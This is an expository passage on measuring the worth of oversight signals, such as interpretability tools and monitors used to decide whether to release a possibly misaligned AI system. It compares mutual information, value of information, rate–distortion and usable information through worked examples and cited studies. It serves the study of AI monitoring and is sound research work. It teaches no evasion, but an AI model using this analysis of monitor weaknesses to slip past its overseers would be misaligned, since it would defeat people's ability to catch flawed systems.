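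Mutual information ranks every pair of signals, even when which one is better depends on the decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) recalls an older result that a signal can have more mutual information with the state for every prior and still be worse for some decisions. For example, suppose two witnesses report a coin flip. The first always answers and is right 90% of the time, while the second is never wrong but says nothing 40% of the time. The second witness provides at least as much information whatever the coin's bias. For a fair coin, the second provides 0.600 bits and the first provides 0.531. But someone who has to call a fair coin will be right 90% of the time with the first witness and only 80% with the second, because they have to guess whenever the second says nothing.

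### A signal with twice the information and none of the value

Rauh and colleagues also constructed an example in which the gap between bits and value is far wider than it is for Tools B and C. Their version is abstract, but it can be read as a repair decision. A system is either sound or has one of two faults. An overseer can afford one repair, and earns 1 for repairing a fault that is present and 0 otherwise. One of two signals, X₁ or X₂, is available before the overseer chooses. Out of eight typical systems, the readings are distributed like this:

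| Reading | Sound | Fault 1 | Fault 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X₂ = 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The entropy of the state is 1.561 bits. If X₁ is 0, two equally likely possibilities remain, or 1 bit. If X₁ is 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which gives 1.5 bits. Each reading occurs half the time, so

I(S;X₁) = 1.561 − (1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.311 bits.

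If X₂ is 0, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, or 0.811 bits of entropy. If X₂ is 1, the two faults are equally likely, or 1 bit:

I(S;X₂) = 1.561 − (0.811 + 1)/2 = 0.656 bits.

(Rauh and colleagues print about 0.415 bits where this calculation has 0.811, but 0.811 is what their probabilities give. X₂ has more information either way.)

Without a signal, the best policy is to repair Fault 1 every time, which succeeds for three systems in eight. With X₁, the overseer repairs Fault 1 when the reading is 0 and Fault 2 when it is 1. Each choice succeeds for two systems, for a total of four in eight. With X₂, the overseer repairs Fault 1 when the reading is 0, which succeeds for one system. A reading of 1 makes the two faults equally likely, so either repair succeeds for two systems. The total is three in eight, the same as with no signal. The value of X₁ is therefore 1/8 and the value of X₂ is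 0, even though X₂ provides twice as much information.

Much of what X₂ reveals is that a system is sound, and in that case it doesn't matter which repair the overseer chooses. The objection that the bits were about the wrong variable, which also arises for Tool A, doesn't explain why the signals differ in value. To choose perfectly, the overseer only needs to know whether Fault 2 is present, and both signals supply 0.311 bits about that. When either signal reads 0, Fault 2 is absent, and when either reads 1, it is present half the time. Yet X₁ is worth 1/8 and X₂ is worth nothing, because they leave different doubts about the systems without Fault 2. After X₂ = 1, all of those systems have Fault 1, so repairing Fault 2 is no better than repairing Fault 1. After X₁ = 1, half of them are sound and lose nothing from the wrong repair, so repairing Fault 2 is the better choice.

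Noise doesn't explain this either, since the richer signal in another of their examples has none. In that example, a system is equally likely to be useless, useful or dangerous. Releasing it yields 0, 1 or −1 respectively, and withholding it yields 0. One signal always identifies the useless systems. It supplies 0.918 bits but has no value, because useful and dangerous systems remain equally likely among the rest. A second signal clears half of the useless systems, half of the useful ones and none of the dangerous ones. It supplies only 0.252 bits, but it lets the overseer safely release a third of all systems. Half of those are useful, so the signal's value is 1/6.

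### What an explanation is worth to a person

These values are all calculated for an ideal reasoner who knows every error rate and never miscalculates. Real overseers might ignore a good signal or trust a bad one. Guo and colleagues therefore define three values for an explanation, which separate the potential gain from the gain people actually achieve.

R(V) is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees V, and R(∅) is the expected payoff with no signal. X is everything shown about the case, such as the text of a review or the readings from a tool, and A is the decision a person makes without the explanation.

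The theoretic value of an explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using the facts of the case perfectly. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula because an explanation computed from those facts gives an ideal reasoner no new information. If the theoretic value is small, no explanation will help much with the decision, and the researcher should choose another task.

The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(A). For R(A), the ideal reasoner sees only the person's decision and makes the best use of it. The difference is the part of the possible gain that the person's decisions don't already capture. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much of this gap the explanation alone would close, by giving the ideal reasoner both the decision and the explanation.

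The behavioural value is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it. Measuring it requires an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. The value can be negative.

Suppose a team of overseers receives Tool B's raw readings instead of its flags. An expert could work out the flags from the readings, so the theoretic value is 0.74. The team can't interpret the readings and withholds every system. Its decisions therefore contain no information, and the human-complementary value is also 0.74. The team then gets a display that makes the readings easier to understand, and begins to release half of the systems that Tool B would have cleared, chosen roughly at random. The average payoff rises from 0 to 0.37, so the behavioural value is 0.37. A better display or some training could add another 0.37. For a second team that was already releasing half of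 the cleared systems before it saw the display, the initial human-complementary value would be only 0.37.

Guo and colleagues applied these definitions to two published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. An ideal reasoner who saw only their answers would have gained about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive. Nearly all the explanations could add almost nothing to the information already in people's own decisions, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study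 of people working without explanations.

The fake-review experiment also tested highlighting random words. This raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 10 that overlaps the interval for the real highlights. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people read more carefully. A behavioural value shows that giving people an explanation helped them, but a comparison like this one is needed to tell whether the explanation's content was responsible.

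### Whose payoffs, and whose prior?

Critics of the value of information mainly object that it is undefined until someone fixes the payoffs and the prior. Guo and colleagues concede that the payoffs may be unknown or disputed. They point out that doctors consider a missed diagnosis more or less serious depending on the patient's age.

Disagreement over the payoffs can change the answer. The table below varies only the loss from releasing a misaligned system. Tool B supplies 0.033 bits in every row, and Tool C supplies 0.035.

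| Loss | Best choice without a tool | Value of Tool B | Value of Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10 | Release | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50 | Release | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | Withhold | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 200 | Withhold | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Tool B doesn't change the decision when the loss is 5, because even a system it has flagged is worth releasing, or when the loss is 1,000, because even its all-clear is too weak to justify a release. The tools are worth most near a loss of 99, where the overseer would otherwise have no reason to prefer one action to the other. Vendors could therefore quote the value of their tool at a loss that favors it, such as 10 for Tool C or 200 for Tool B, without making any arithmetic error.

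The prior matters just as much. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) note in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that an agent has to know or estimate the prior to choose the best action. For a rare failure, an estimate within a factor of two would be good, but an error of that size is enough to change the result for Tool C. If 0.5% of systems were misaligned instead of 1%, with the loss back at 200, Tool C's value would rise from 0 to 0.495, while its mutual information would fall from 0.035 to 0.020 bits. At 5%, Tool B would supply 0.149 bits, more than four times as many as at 1%, but its value would drop from 0.74 to 0. Mutual information also requires a prior, but it changes gradually with it, while the value of information can appear or vanish at a threshold.

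Bertschinger and Rauh show, as a step in one of their proofs, that replacing a prior p with another prior q has the same effect on the best expected payoff as keeping p and multiplying the payoffs in each state by q(s)/p(s). Halving the chance of misalignment is therefore almost the same as halving the loss. Tool C is worth 0.495 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. This makes the problem a little smaller, because people who disagree about both the chance and the loss only have to settle, roughly, the product of the two.

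They may not even need to settle the size of the loss. At a 1% chance of misalignment, Tool B is worth at least 0.40 for any loss between 50 and 540, so two people who disagree tenfold about the harm could still agree to buy it for 0.40. By the same calculation, they couldn't agree about Tool C until they had narrowed the range. Guo and colleagues suggest evaluating an explanation over a class of decision problems when it isn't certain which one applies.

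Some research isn't meant to inform a decision. Ten years before Howard's paper, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure based on Shannon's for experiments meant to produce knowledge about the world, and contrasted it with Blackwell's way of comparing experiments. A scientist who wants to find out how a model stores facts can use Lindley's measure to evaluate the work, but not the value of information, which requires a list of actions and payoffs that the scientist doesn't have.

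An overseer who has to release or withhold a system, by contrast, can't avoid making an assumption about the loss from misalignment, because either decision implies one. If a system has a 1% chance of being misaligned and releasing it would otherwise be worth 1, an overseer who withholds it is acting as if the loss were at least 99, and one who releases it is acting as if the loss were at most 99.

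## The case for rate–distortion: how few bits are enough

Overseers have limited time and attention, so a thousand-page report that nobody finishes may do less good than a single page. Mutual information and the value of information both score a signal as if the overseer could absorb all of it. Rate–distortion theory, which Shannon developed most fully in a 1959 paper, takes the limit into account.

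Let S be the state, Ŝ the description the overseer relies on, and d(s,ŝ) the distortion, the cost of relying on ŝ when the truth is s. The rate–distortion function gives the fewest bits that keep the average distortion within a tolerance D:

R(D) = min I(S;Ŝ), over all ways of producing Ŝ from S with E[d(S,Ŝ)] ≤ D.

The rate is itself a mutual information, so the theory keeps Shannon's way of counting. But it treats bits as something to economise on.

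### Half a bit about a coin

Suppose a wrong call on a fair coin costs 1 and a right call costs nothing, so that D is simply the error rate. Then, for D between 0 and 0.5,

R(D) = 1 − H(D),

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The reason is that someone who has the description is unsure of the coin only to the extent that they are unsure whether the description is wrong. If it is wrong a share D of the time, that leaves at most H(D) bits of uncertainty, so the description must have supplied at least 1 − H(D). A witness who errs at random that often supplies exactly this amount.

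H(D) is half a bit when D is 0.11, so half a bit is enough to call the coin correctly 89% of the time. Someone reporting a single flip still has to say "heads" or "tails", and the half bit measures how much information that unreliable word gives about the flip. Messages get shorter only when they describe many flips together. Someone with 500 binary digits to describe 1,000 flips could report every other flip and leave the reader to guess the rest, and the reader would get 75% right. Shannon proved that better codes for long sequences can get as close as we like to 89% with the same number of digits per flip.

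The curve also shows when a signal carries more information than its user needs. The witness who was right 90% of the time supplied 0.531 bits, the minimum for that accuracy. The witness who was never wrong but sometimes silent supplied 0.600 bits. A caller using that witness achieved 80% accuracy, which requires only 0.278 bits.

Returns diminish along the curve. The first tenth of a bit cuts the error rate from 50% to 32%, while the last tenth cuts it only from 1.3% to zero. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which models a consumer with limited attention, explains that, in general, the improvements needing the fewest bits come first, so each further gain in accuracy takes more bits than the last.

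### Which bits to get first

A wrong guess about the coin is equally bad either way. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) points out that when some errors are worse than others, the distortion function determines which bits are worth having first. The overseer's priorities enter through this function.

Suppose a system has ten independent yes/no properties, each equally likely to be yes or no. One property is dangerous, and a wrong answer about it adds 100 to the overseer's loss. The other nine are harmless, and each wrong answer about them adds 1. An overseer who knows nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 + 9 × 0.5 × 1 = 54.5.

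| What the overseer learns | Bits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 54.5 |
| One harmless property | 1 | 54.0 |
| All nine harmless properties | 9 | 50.0 |
| The dangerous property, with 89% accuracy | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| The dangerous property | 1 | 4.5 |
| All ten properties | 10 | 0 |

An overseer who can absorb only one bit gains the same mutual information from any of the ten properties. But the expected loss falls by 50 if the bit is about the dangerous property and by 0.5 if it is about any other. Even half a bit about the dangerous property reduces the expected loss more than nine bits about the rest. The optimal allocation of one bit puts about 99% of it on the dangerous property and spreads the remainder over the others, which leaves an expected loss of 4.4.

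Researchers who score a tool on how closely it reconstructs a model's internal activity have also chosen a distortion function, though usually one that doesn't account for how dangerous an error is.

### Stratonovich's value curve

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich approached the same trade-off from the other side, by fixing the number of bits and asking for the highest payoff they could bring. In the notation used so far, the value curve is

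Best(R) = max VOI(V), over all signals V with I(S;V) ≤ R.

Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, list the main properties of the value of information. It is zero at zero bits and rises with R, and its slope never increases. They also note that it corresponds to the rate–distortion trade-off, with the loss from a bad decision as the distortion. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, explain that the curve can also be read in the other direction, to find the fewest bits that could achieve a required performance.

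A standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds points on the curve. It starts from any rule that gives a probability P(a|s) to each action in each state, and repeats two steps:

1. Average the rule over the states to get q(a), the overall frequency of each action.
2. Replace the rule with P(a|s) ∝ q(a) × exp(β × u(a,s)).

When the rule stops changing, its expected payoff and its mutual information with the state give one point on the curve. The number β sets how much weight payoff gets relative to bits, so a different β gives a different point.

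For the release decision, with a 1% chance of misalignment and a loss of 200, the curve looks like this:

| Bits about misalignment | Value of the best possible signal | Value of the tool with that many bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 0.51 | |
| 0.0200 | 0.75 | |
| 0.0332 | 0.90 | 0.74 (Tool B) |
| 0.0354 | 0.91 | 0 (Tool C) |
| 0.0808 | 0.99 | |

An eighth of the available information could provide half of the available value. The signal that does this misses only 1.6% of misaligned systems but wrongly flags 46% of aligned ones. Tool C provides three and a half times as many bits but is worthless because it misses half of the misaligned systems, even though it raises no false alarms. When bits are scarce, this overseer should prefer a signal that rarely misses a misaligned system, even if it raises many false alarms.

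The curve largely reconciles the two rival measures by relating the number of bits an overseer uses to the rise in expected payoff. The number of bits a signal carries sets an upper limit on its value, but its value can fall anywhere below that limit, as Tool C's does. Stratonovich also studied the lower limit, the worst expected payoff possible with a given number of bits, as Belavkin (2014) describes in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*. This limit falls as the number of bits increases, because someone who consistently draws the wrong conclusion from a signal does more damage if the signal carries more bits.

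Sometimes the ceiling has a simple formula. If an unknown quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the smallest possible root-mean-square error with I bits is σ × 2^(−I), so each bit halves the error. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe used a formula of this kind to study forecasts of daily changes in the price of Bitcoin. They estimated how much information past prices contained about the next day's change, then used that to estimate the smallest error any forecasting model could achieve. An evaluator could use such a limit to tell whether a poor result comes from the forecaster or from the data.

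Bits measure how much of the overseer's attention a description uses only if S includes everything the description might convey. Tool A's 20 bits about writing style use up attention even though none of them concern misalignment. In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy raise the same problem for AI agents. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment can be very efficient at collecting facts that are no use to its designer. They therefore have the agent choose what to learn by weighing the number of bits it needs against how far its performance would fall short of the best possible.

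### Testing the trade-off on people

The information bottleneck, a method from 1999, also separates the bits a description contains from the bits that matter. X is the full detail, Z a simplified description of it, and Y whatever the reader wants to predict. The method looks for the Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z).

The first term rewards bits about Y, and the second penalizes every bit about X. Rate–distortion theory gives the same trade-off if the distortion is the logarithmic penalty from the case for mutual information. The bottleneck therefore has no separate way to specify how bad a mistake is. If Y is the full list of ten properties, the dangerous one counts as one bit in ten. The overseer can drop the harmless properties from Y, but this is cruder than setting a penalty for each error.

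*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tests whether explanations with more bits are more work for human readers and whether those with more distortion leave them understanding less. The explanations described reward functions, the rules an AI agent uses to score how good each situation is. In the first task, each square of a 5 × 5 grid had a value between −1 and +1. In one grid the values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions and gave each region a single value.

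The number of bits was the mutual information between the squares and the regions, which is at most 3 for eight regions. The distortion was the average squared error in predicting a square's value from its region. Adding bits to a well-designed map lowers its distortion, so to vary the two separately, the researchers also made maps whose regions were designed to predict a square's row or column. A map of vertical strips can have as many bits as a well-designed map while revealing much less about the values.

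Fifty-one people completed the grid survey online, and the analysis included 45 of them. Each saw one map for each of the two grids and took two tests of understanding. In the ranking test, they ranked the squares by importance, and their score was how much their pairwise comparisons overlapped with the true ones. In the path test, they tried to draw the best route from a start square to a goal, scoring 1 for the best possible route and 0 for the worst. They then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

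A second survey replaced the squares with 122 colours. It had 47 participants, and the analysis used 45 of them. A colour's value was its amount of blue. A harder version divided the blue scale into eight bands, with values in no particular order. Some of the misleading maps grouped colours by how red they were.

The table gives rank correlations, where −1 would mean that one quantity always falls as the other rises.

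| Task | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, steady scale | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, eight bands | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Understanding fell as distortion rose in every case except the path test with colours. Workload rose clearly with bits in only one of the four cases. When the researchers pooled the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between participants, the link between bits and workload was significant for both grids and colours. The path test with colours still showed no significant link between understanding and distortion.

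Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons for that exception. Some people found the best route by luck, even with a useless map. Also, the colour map was separate from the grid where people drew the route, so they had to translate between the two. The second reason matters for oversight because an accurate explanation may not help if it is in a different form from the decision.

The strongest correlations, those with the ranking test, are the least surprising, because a participant who faithfully copies a misleading heat map will rank the squares wrongly. The ranking test therefore partly measures whether people can read a heat map. The path test is closer to a decision, and its correlation with distortion was weaker. The study didn't report how well bits alone predicted understanding, so we can't tell from it whether distortion is the better predictor. Making the well-designed maps also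 required knowing the true reward function, which an overseer investigating an unfamiliar system doesn't have.

### How much can people pass on?

If people can handle only so many bits, that should limit how well they can direct an AI system as well as how well they can understand it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives such a limit. A person's values shape an internal judgement, the judgement shapes the feedback the person gives, and the AI system receives only the feedback. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can contain at most C bits of information about the values, where C is the capacity of the narrower of the two stages.

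Now suppose the person has one of M equally likely aims, and the system has to act on the right one. If a right action costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, Cao's bound becomes

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible aims and a capacity of 4 bits, the system must be wrong at least half the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take at least 8 bits. Both bounds follow from Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how often anyone with too little information can pick the right item from a list.

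Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot overcome the limit. This is because the proof allows one feedback signal for each aim. More examples can teach the system how people express themselves, but they reveal nothing more about the aim behind a new piece of feedback. If the system could ask about the same aim 20 times and get independent answers, it could receive up to 20 × C bits. Repetition would help less if every answer came from the same oversimplified judgement.

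The bound also assumes that every action suits at most one of the M aims. That rules out cautious actions that are acceptable under many aims, such as doing nothing until someone has checked. A system with such an option may avoid serious mistakes even if it can't identify the aim. Cao says that anyone applying the bound has to check this assumption for each task, and leaves measuring human capacity to future work.

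*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies the other direction, in which a more capable agent must convey its intentions to a less capable one. Each agent is a simple machine with a fixed number of memory states, and an agent with fewer states can tell fewer histories apart. In one simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes of history and an agent with one state distinguished 289. The estimated critical rate from these counts is log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits per step.

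A counting argument proves the lower limit. With R bits per step, the sender has 2^R messages. If the receiver lumps together more than 2^R situations that the sender can tell apart, at least two of them must share a message under any code, and the receiver will sometimes misread the sender's intention. The argument assumes that both agents respond to the same history and that the receiver's categories are merged versions of the sender's. The proof that errors shrink rapidly above the threshold also assumes that the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender observes and that situations are independent from one step to the next.

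Counting categories can greatly overstate how many bits communication requires. Nixon calculated a required rate of 0.29 bits per step, instead of 1.4, when the agents in that environment acted at random. The rate fell to 0.08 when they followed sensible policies, which kept them in a few common situations. Nixon also acknowledges that the theory counts every distinction equally, including those that make no difference to the best action. In the ten-property example, it would count all ten bits as necessary for the overseer, even though one bit removes more than 90% of the expected loss.

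Nixon applies the result to human oversight of AI, but describes these applications as qualitative. They suggest that communication gets harder as the gap in capacity grows. They don't give a figure for any real person and model, because nobody can yet count the distinctions that either draws. The two theories show that a limited channel makes errors unavoidable under stated conditions, but neither shows that human overseers have reached such a limit.

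### Rare disasters and unknown budgets

Rate–distortion theory normally limits the average distortion, which can be low even when a summary occasionally causes a disastrous loss. A summary that causes a loss of 1 every time has the same average distortion as one that causes a loss of 1,000 once in 1,000 times and no loss otherwise. Belavkin makes the same point with two gambles on a fair coin, one to win or lose $1 and the other to win or lose $1,000. Both average zero, but most people would consider the second riskier.

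Part of the answer is to include the full loss from a disaster in the distortion function, as in the release decision, where that loss is 200. An overseer who still distrusts averages can add a hard limit, such as never releasing a misaligned system. With that limit, an average payoff of 0.65 requires at least 0.0153 bits. This is less than 1% more than without the limit, because the ideal signal already missed very few misaligned systems.

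Verifying that a real tool meets such a limit is much harder. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than one misaligned system in 200, an evaluator would have to test it on about 600 misaligned systems, chosen at random from the kind it will face, with no misses. That is more than ten times the number of models in AuditBench, which has 56.

The more basic objection is that nobody knows an overseer's capacity in bits. People in the heat-map experiments handled at most 3 bits in the grid task, and even there the link between bits and reported effort was uneven. A page of ordinary prose contains far more bits, yet most adults can read it in a few minutes. Effort seems to depend heavily on how familiar the material is and how it is laid out, so the amount of attention each bit requires may not be fixed.

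An overseer can still use the theory to decide what to look at first. In the ten-property example, the budget goes first to the dangerous property, whether the overseer can absorb half a bit or five bits. The theory helps less with choosing between a clear explanation of that property and an obscure one. If both contain the same information, they have the same rate and the same achievable distortion, even if the overseer can understand only one of them.

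## Information that is present and information an overseer can use

Mutual information counts an encrypted report as fully informative even if the overseer can't decrypt it. The usual form of the value of information has the same flaw, because both measures assume the reader can extract everything a signal contains. People who have tried to define knowledge or understanding disagree about whether to keep that assumption.

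### The computer and its case

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) asked how to tell from physics alone that knowledge is accumulating somewhere. Flint wanted a test that would work on a machine whose answers might be untruthful. Mutual information looks promising at first. Suppose a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores the object's position in memory. An experimenter could repeat the search many times with the object in different places and compare the computer's physical state with the object's position. The mutual information between the two would rise as the search progressed, and the experimenter would not need to know how the computer stores positions.

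Flint objects that the computer's metal case would pass the same test. Light from the object strikes the case as well as the camera, and each photon may dislodge an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time these changes could contain a lot of information about where the object is, but nobody would say that the case has found the object.

A second counterexample concerns self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), so the computer's mutual information with itself was already at its maximum before it began. By this measure, any object, even a rock, has perfect knowledge of itself. Flint concluded that knowledge requires information, but that the information must also be useful and accessible.

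One reader replied that mutual information is still the right place to start. On this view, the case does have knowledge of the most basic kind, but a fuller definition would also require the information to be accessible, meaning that gaining it makes its holder better at reaching a given goal. The position in the computer's memory meets this requirement, but the marks on the case do not. Defining the goal is hard for an arbitrary physical object but easier for an overseer, who already has a decision to make.

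Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, defended mutual information in another way, by asking what the observer knows beforehand. Many things besides the object affect the case, and an observer who is unsure about them can't tell which marks the object made. Varma's comparison is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each digit A of a message with a random key digit B to produce a coded digit C. Without the key, C has no information about A. With the key, it has all of it:

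I(A;C) = 0, but I(A;C|B) = H(A).

So the marks on the case may be informative only to someone who already knows what else has struck it.

This answers the first counterexample well but not the second. The computer with the microscope already contains everything it needs, with no key missing, but it still has work to do before it can use any of it. In the next post, *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried grouping a machine's many physical states into a few digital ones. A reader pointed out that the physical state determines the digital state, so the mutual information between them is just the entropy of the digital state. Flint agreed that the self-knowledge problem remained.

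In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tried defining knowledge by its effect on behaviour. One go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects itself and carries on, and it saves all its sensor data to a hard drive. The second has more mutual information with the track. But if someone swapped a right-hand bend for a left-hand one at the last moment, only the first would drive worse than if the bend had been left-hand all along, because its steering depended on what it had learned about the track.

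This definition fails to count knowledge that goes unused. If a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship then sinks, no action ever depends on the map, yet Flint thought it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. A reader replied that the same is true of the go-kart's hard drive, since somebody could retrieve it. The reader suggested that the two differ in how much computation it takes to get from the record to a better steering decision.

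An overseer deciding which logs to keep should consider all the information they contain, because better tools may later extract what current tools can't. But when deciding whether to release a system today, the overseer can use only the information that someone can already extract.

### An ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The value of information still applies to the sunken map, because it measures how much the map could improve someone's decisions, whether or not anyone uses it. But by this measure, the go-kart's raw sensor log is at least as valuable as any map of the track drawn from it, since an ideal reasoner could draw the map from the log without help.

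Guo and colleagues prove the equivalent result for explanations of AI predictions. Let X be the facts of a case, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation computed from X and Ŷ. As before, R is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees the signals in brackets. Their Proposition 1 is

R(X,Ŷ,Z) = R(X,Ŷ).

The proof applies Blackwell's theorem twice. Anyone who has X and the prediction Ŷ can compute the explanation Z, so the signal with the explanation is a garbling of the signal without it. Anyone who has all three can discard Z, so the reverse is also true. The two signals are therefore equally useful for any decision. If X includes everything the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. An ideal reasoner looking at an X-ray would gain nothing from software that reads the same X-ray, however accurate the software was. As Guo and colleagues point out, anyone who expects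 such an explanation to help people is assuming that people are not ideal reasoners.

The proposition fits questions about a case, such as whether a hotel review is fake, where the model is a fixed tool for finding the answer. An overseer asks about the model itself. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so examining a model's internal activity may reveal something that its inputs and outputs do not.

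This exception disappears for an overseer who holds the model's full weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Let W be the weights and T any deterministic analysis of them. Since W already determines T,

I(S;T|W) = H(S|W) − H(S|W,T) = 0.

T could be a list of internal features, a plain-language summary, or the model's answers to a million test prompts. Each adds zero bits and has zero value to an ideal reasoner.

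If misalignment is a matter of how the system would behave in every situation, the weights settle that too, and H(S|W) is zero. An ideal overseer with a copy of the weights would have none of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty in the release decision and no use for Tool B. By either measure, a company that published its model's weights would have given everyone a complete understanding of how the model behaves. (The earlier calculations avoided this by taking the 1% chance of misalignment as the overseer's actual belief and treating each tool's reading as news.)

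Guo and colleagues describe some ways in which real people differ from the ideal. Some work from a blurred version of the facts. An explanation helps them if its connection with the truth is easier to learn than the facts' connection with it. Others have the right probabilities and choose better actions more often, but don't always choose the best one. Under Guo and colleagues' formula for such choices, an overseer in the release decision would release only 69% of the systems that Tool B clears, and the average payoff would be 0.51 instead of 0.74. An explanation could help this overseer check whether to follow a recommendation. But someone with no idea how predictions or explanations relate to the truth can't benefit from either, unless the explanation directly states something like the chance that the prediction is right.

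### Counting what a reader can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a repair, using the example of the RSA cipher. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could work out the original text from the encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with anything the text is about. But a reader without that computing power finds the original far more useful. Varma's approach doesn't help here, because the reader already has every fact needed to work out the original, and ordinary probability theory treats anything that follows from known facts as known.

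Xu and colleagues therefore specify what the reader can do. Let F be a family of predictors, the rules that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f gives a probability for every state, either after seeing a reading v or after seeing nothing. The reader's uncertainty is the best average logarithmic score that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_F(S) = min E[log₂ 1/f(S)], over all f in F, with no signal,

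H_F(S|V) = min E[log₂ 1/f(S|V)], over all f in F, with the signal.

Usable information is the difference:

I_F(V→S) = H_F(S) − H_F(S|V).

Later papers usually call this V-information, where V stands for the family of predictors, not the signal. The family must let the reader ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed spread, the formula gives the variance explained by a linear regression, up to a constant factor.

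For example, a monitor might use a two-digit code to report whether a system is safe, with the two verdicts equally likely. The first digit is a random key, and the second is the verdict encoded with that key.

| Key | Coded verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | Unsafe |
| 1 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 1 | 1 | Safe |

Someone who compares the digits learns the verdict, so the code has 1 bit of mutual information with it. Neither digit is informative alone, so a reader who can use only one digit, or who can only add up separate evidence from each, gets 0 bits of usable information. If a clerk replaces the code with "same" or "different", that reader's usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 without increasing the mutual information, consistent with the data processing inequality.

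The value of information can be corrected in the same way, by taking the best payoff over only the decision rules that the overseer can carry out. If a correct call has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0, the code is worth 0 to a reader who can use only one digit, and the clerk's version is worth 0.5. An overseer can therefore keep both measures and still account for a reader's limits.

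The weights problem needs a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses to compare what neural networks have learned. It measures the information that a reader can use beyond what they already have:

I_F(T→S|W) = H_F(S|W) − H_F(S|W,T).

The clerk's translation gives 1 usable bit to the limited reader who already has the code, and 0 to a reader who can compare the digits. Similarly, an analysis of a model's weights can give many usable bits to an overseer who has the weights but could not have done the analysis alone.

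### Which reader?

A score in usable bits depends on the family of predictors, just as the value of information depends on the payoffs. Xu and colleagues see making this assumption explicit as an advantage of their measure. The assumption also makes estimation easier. For many families, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, even when the signal has many dimensions. The guarantee is still weak for rare flaws. If the reader never states a probability below 1%, the error bound with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence is at least 0.36 bits, more than four times the total uncertainty in the release decision.

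Nobody has a list of the rules that a human overseer can use. If the measure assumes too few, a good explanation may appear worthless. If it assumes too many, it becomes mutual information again, and every analysis of known weights scores zero. An overseer with a capable AI assistant can use more rules than one working alone, so a tool's score may change when the assistant does.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) presents usable information as a common scale for different comparisons and describes a version for single cases. The single-case version is the reader's score with the signal minus the score without it, and it can be negative. When Tool B flags a misaligned system, the overseer's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 15.4%, a gain of 3.9 bits. When Tool B misses one, the estimate falls from 1% to 0.106%, a loss of 3.2 bits. Even a perfect reasoner would suffer such losses, and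 they don't show in an average. An evaluator can use the single-case scores to find the systems on which a generally useful tool misleads its reader.

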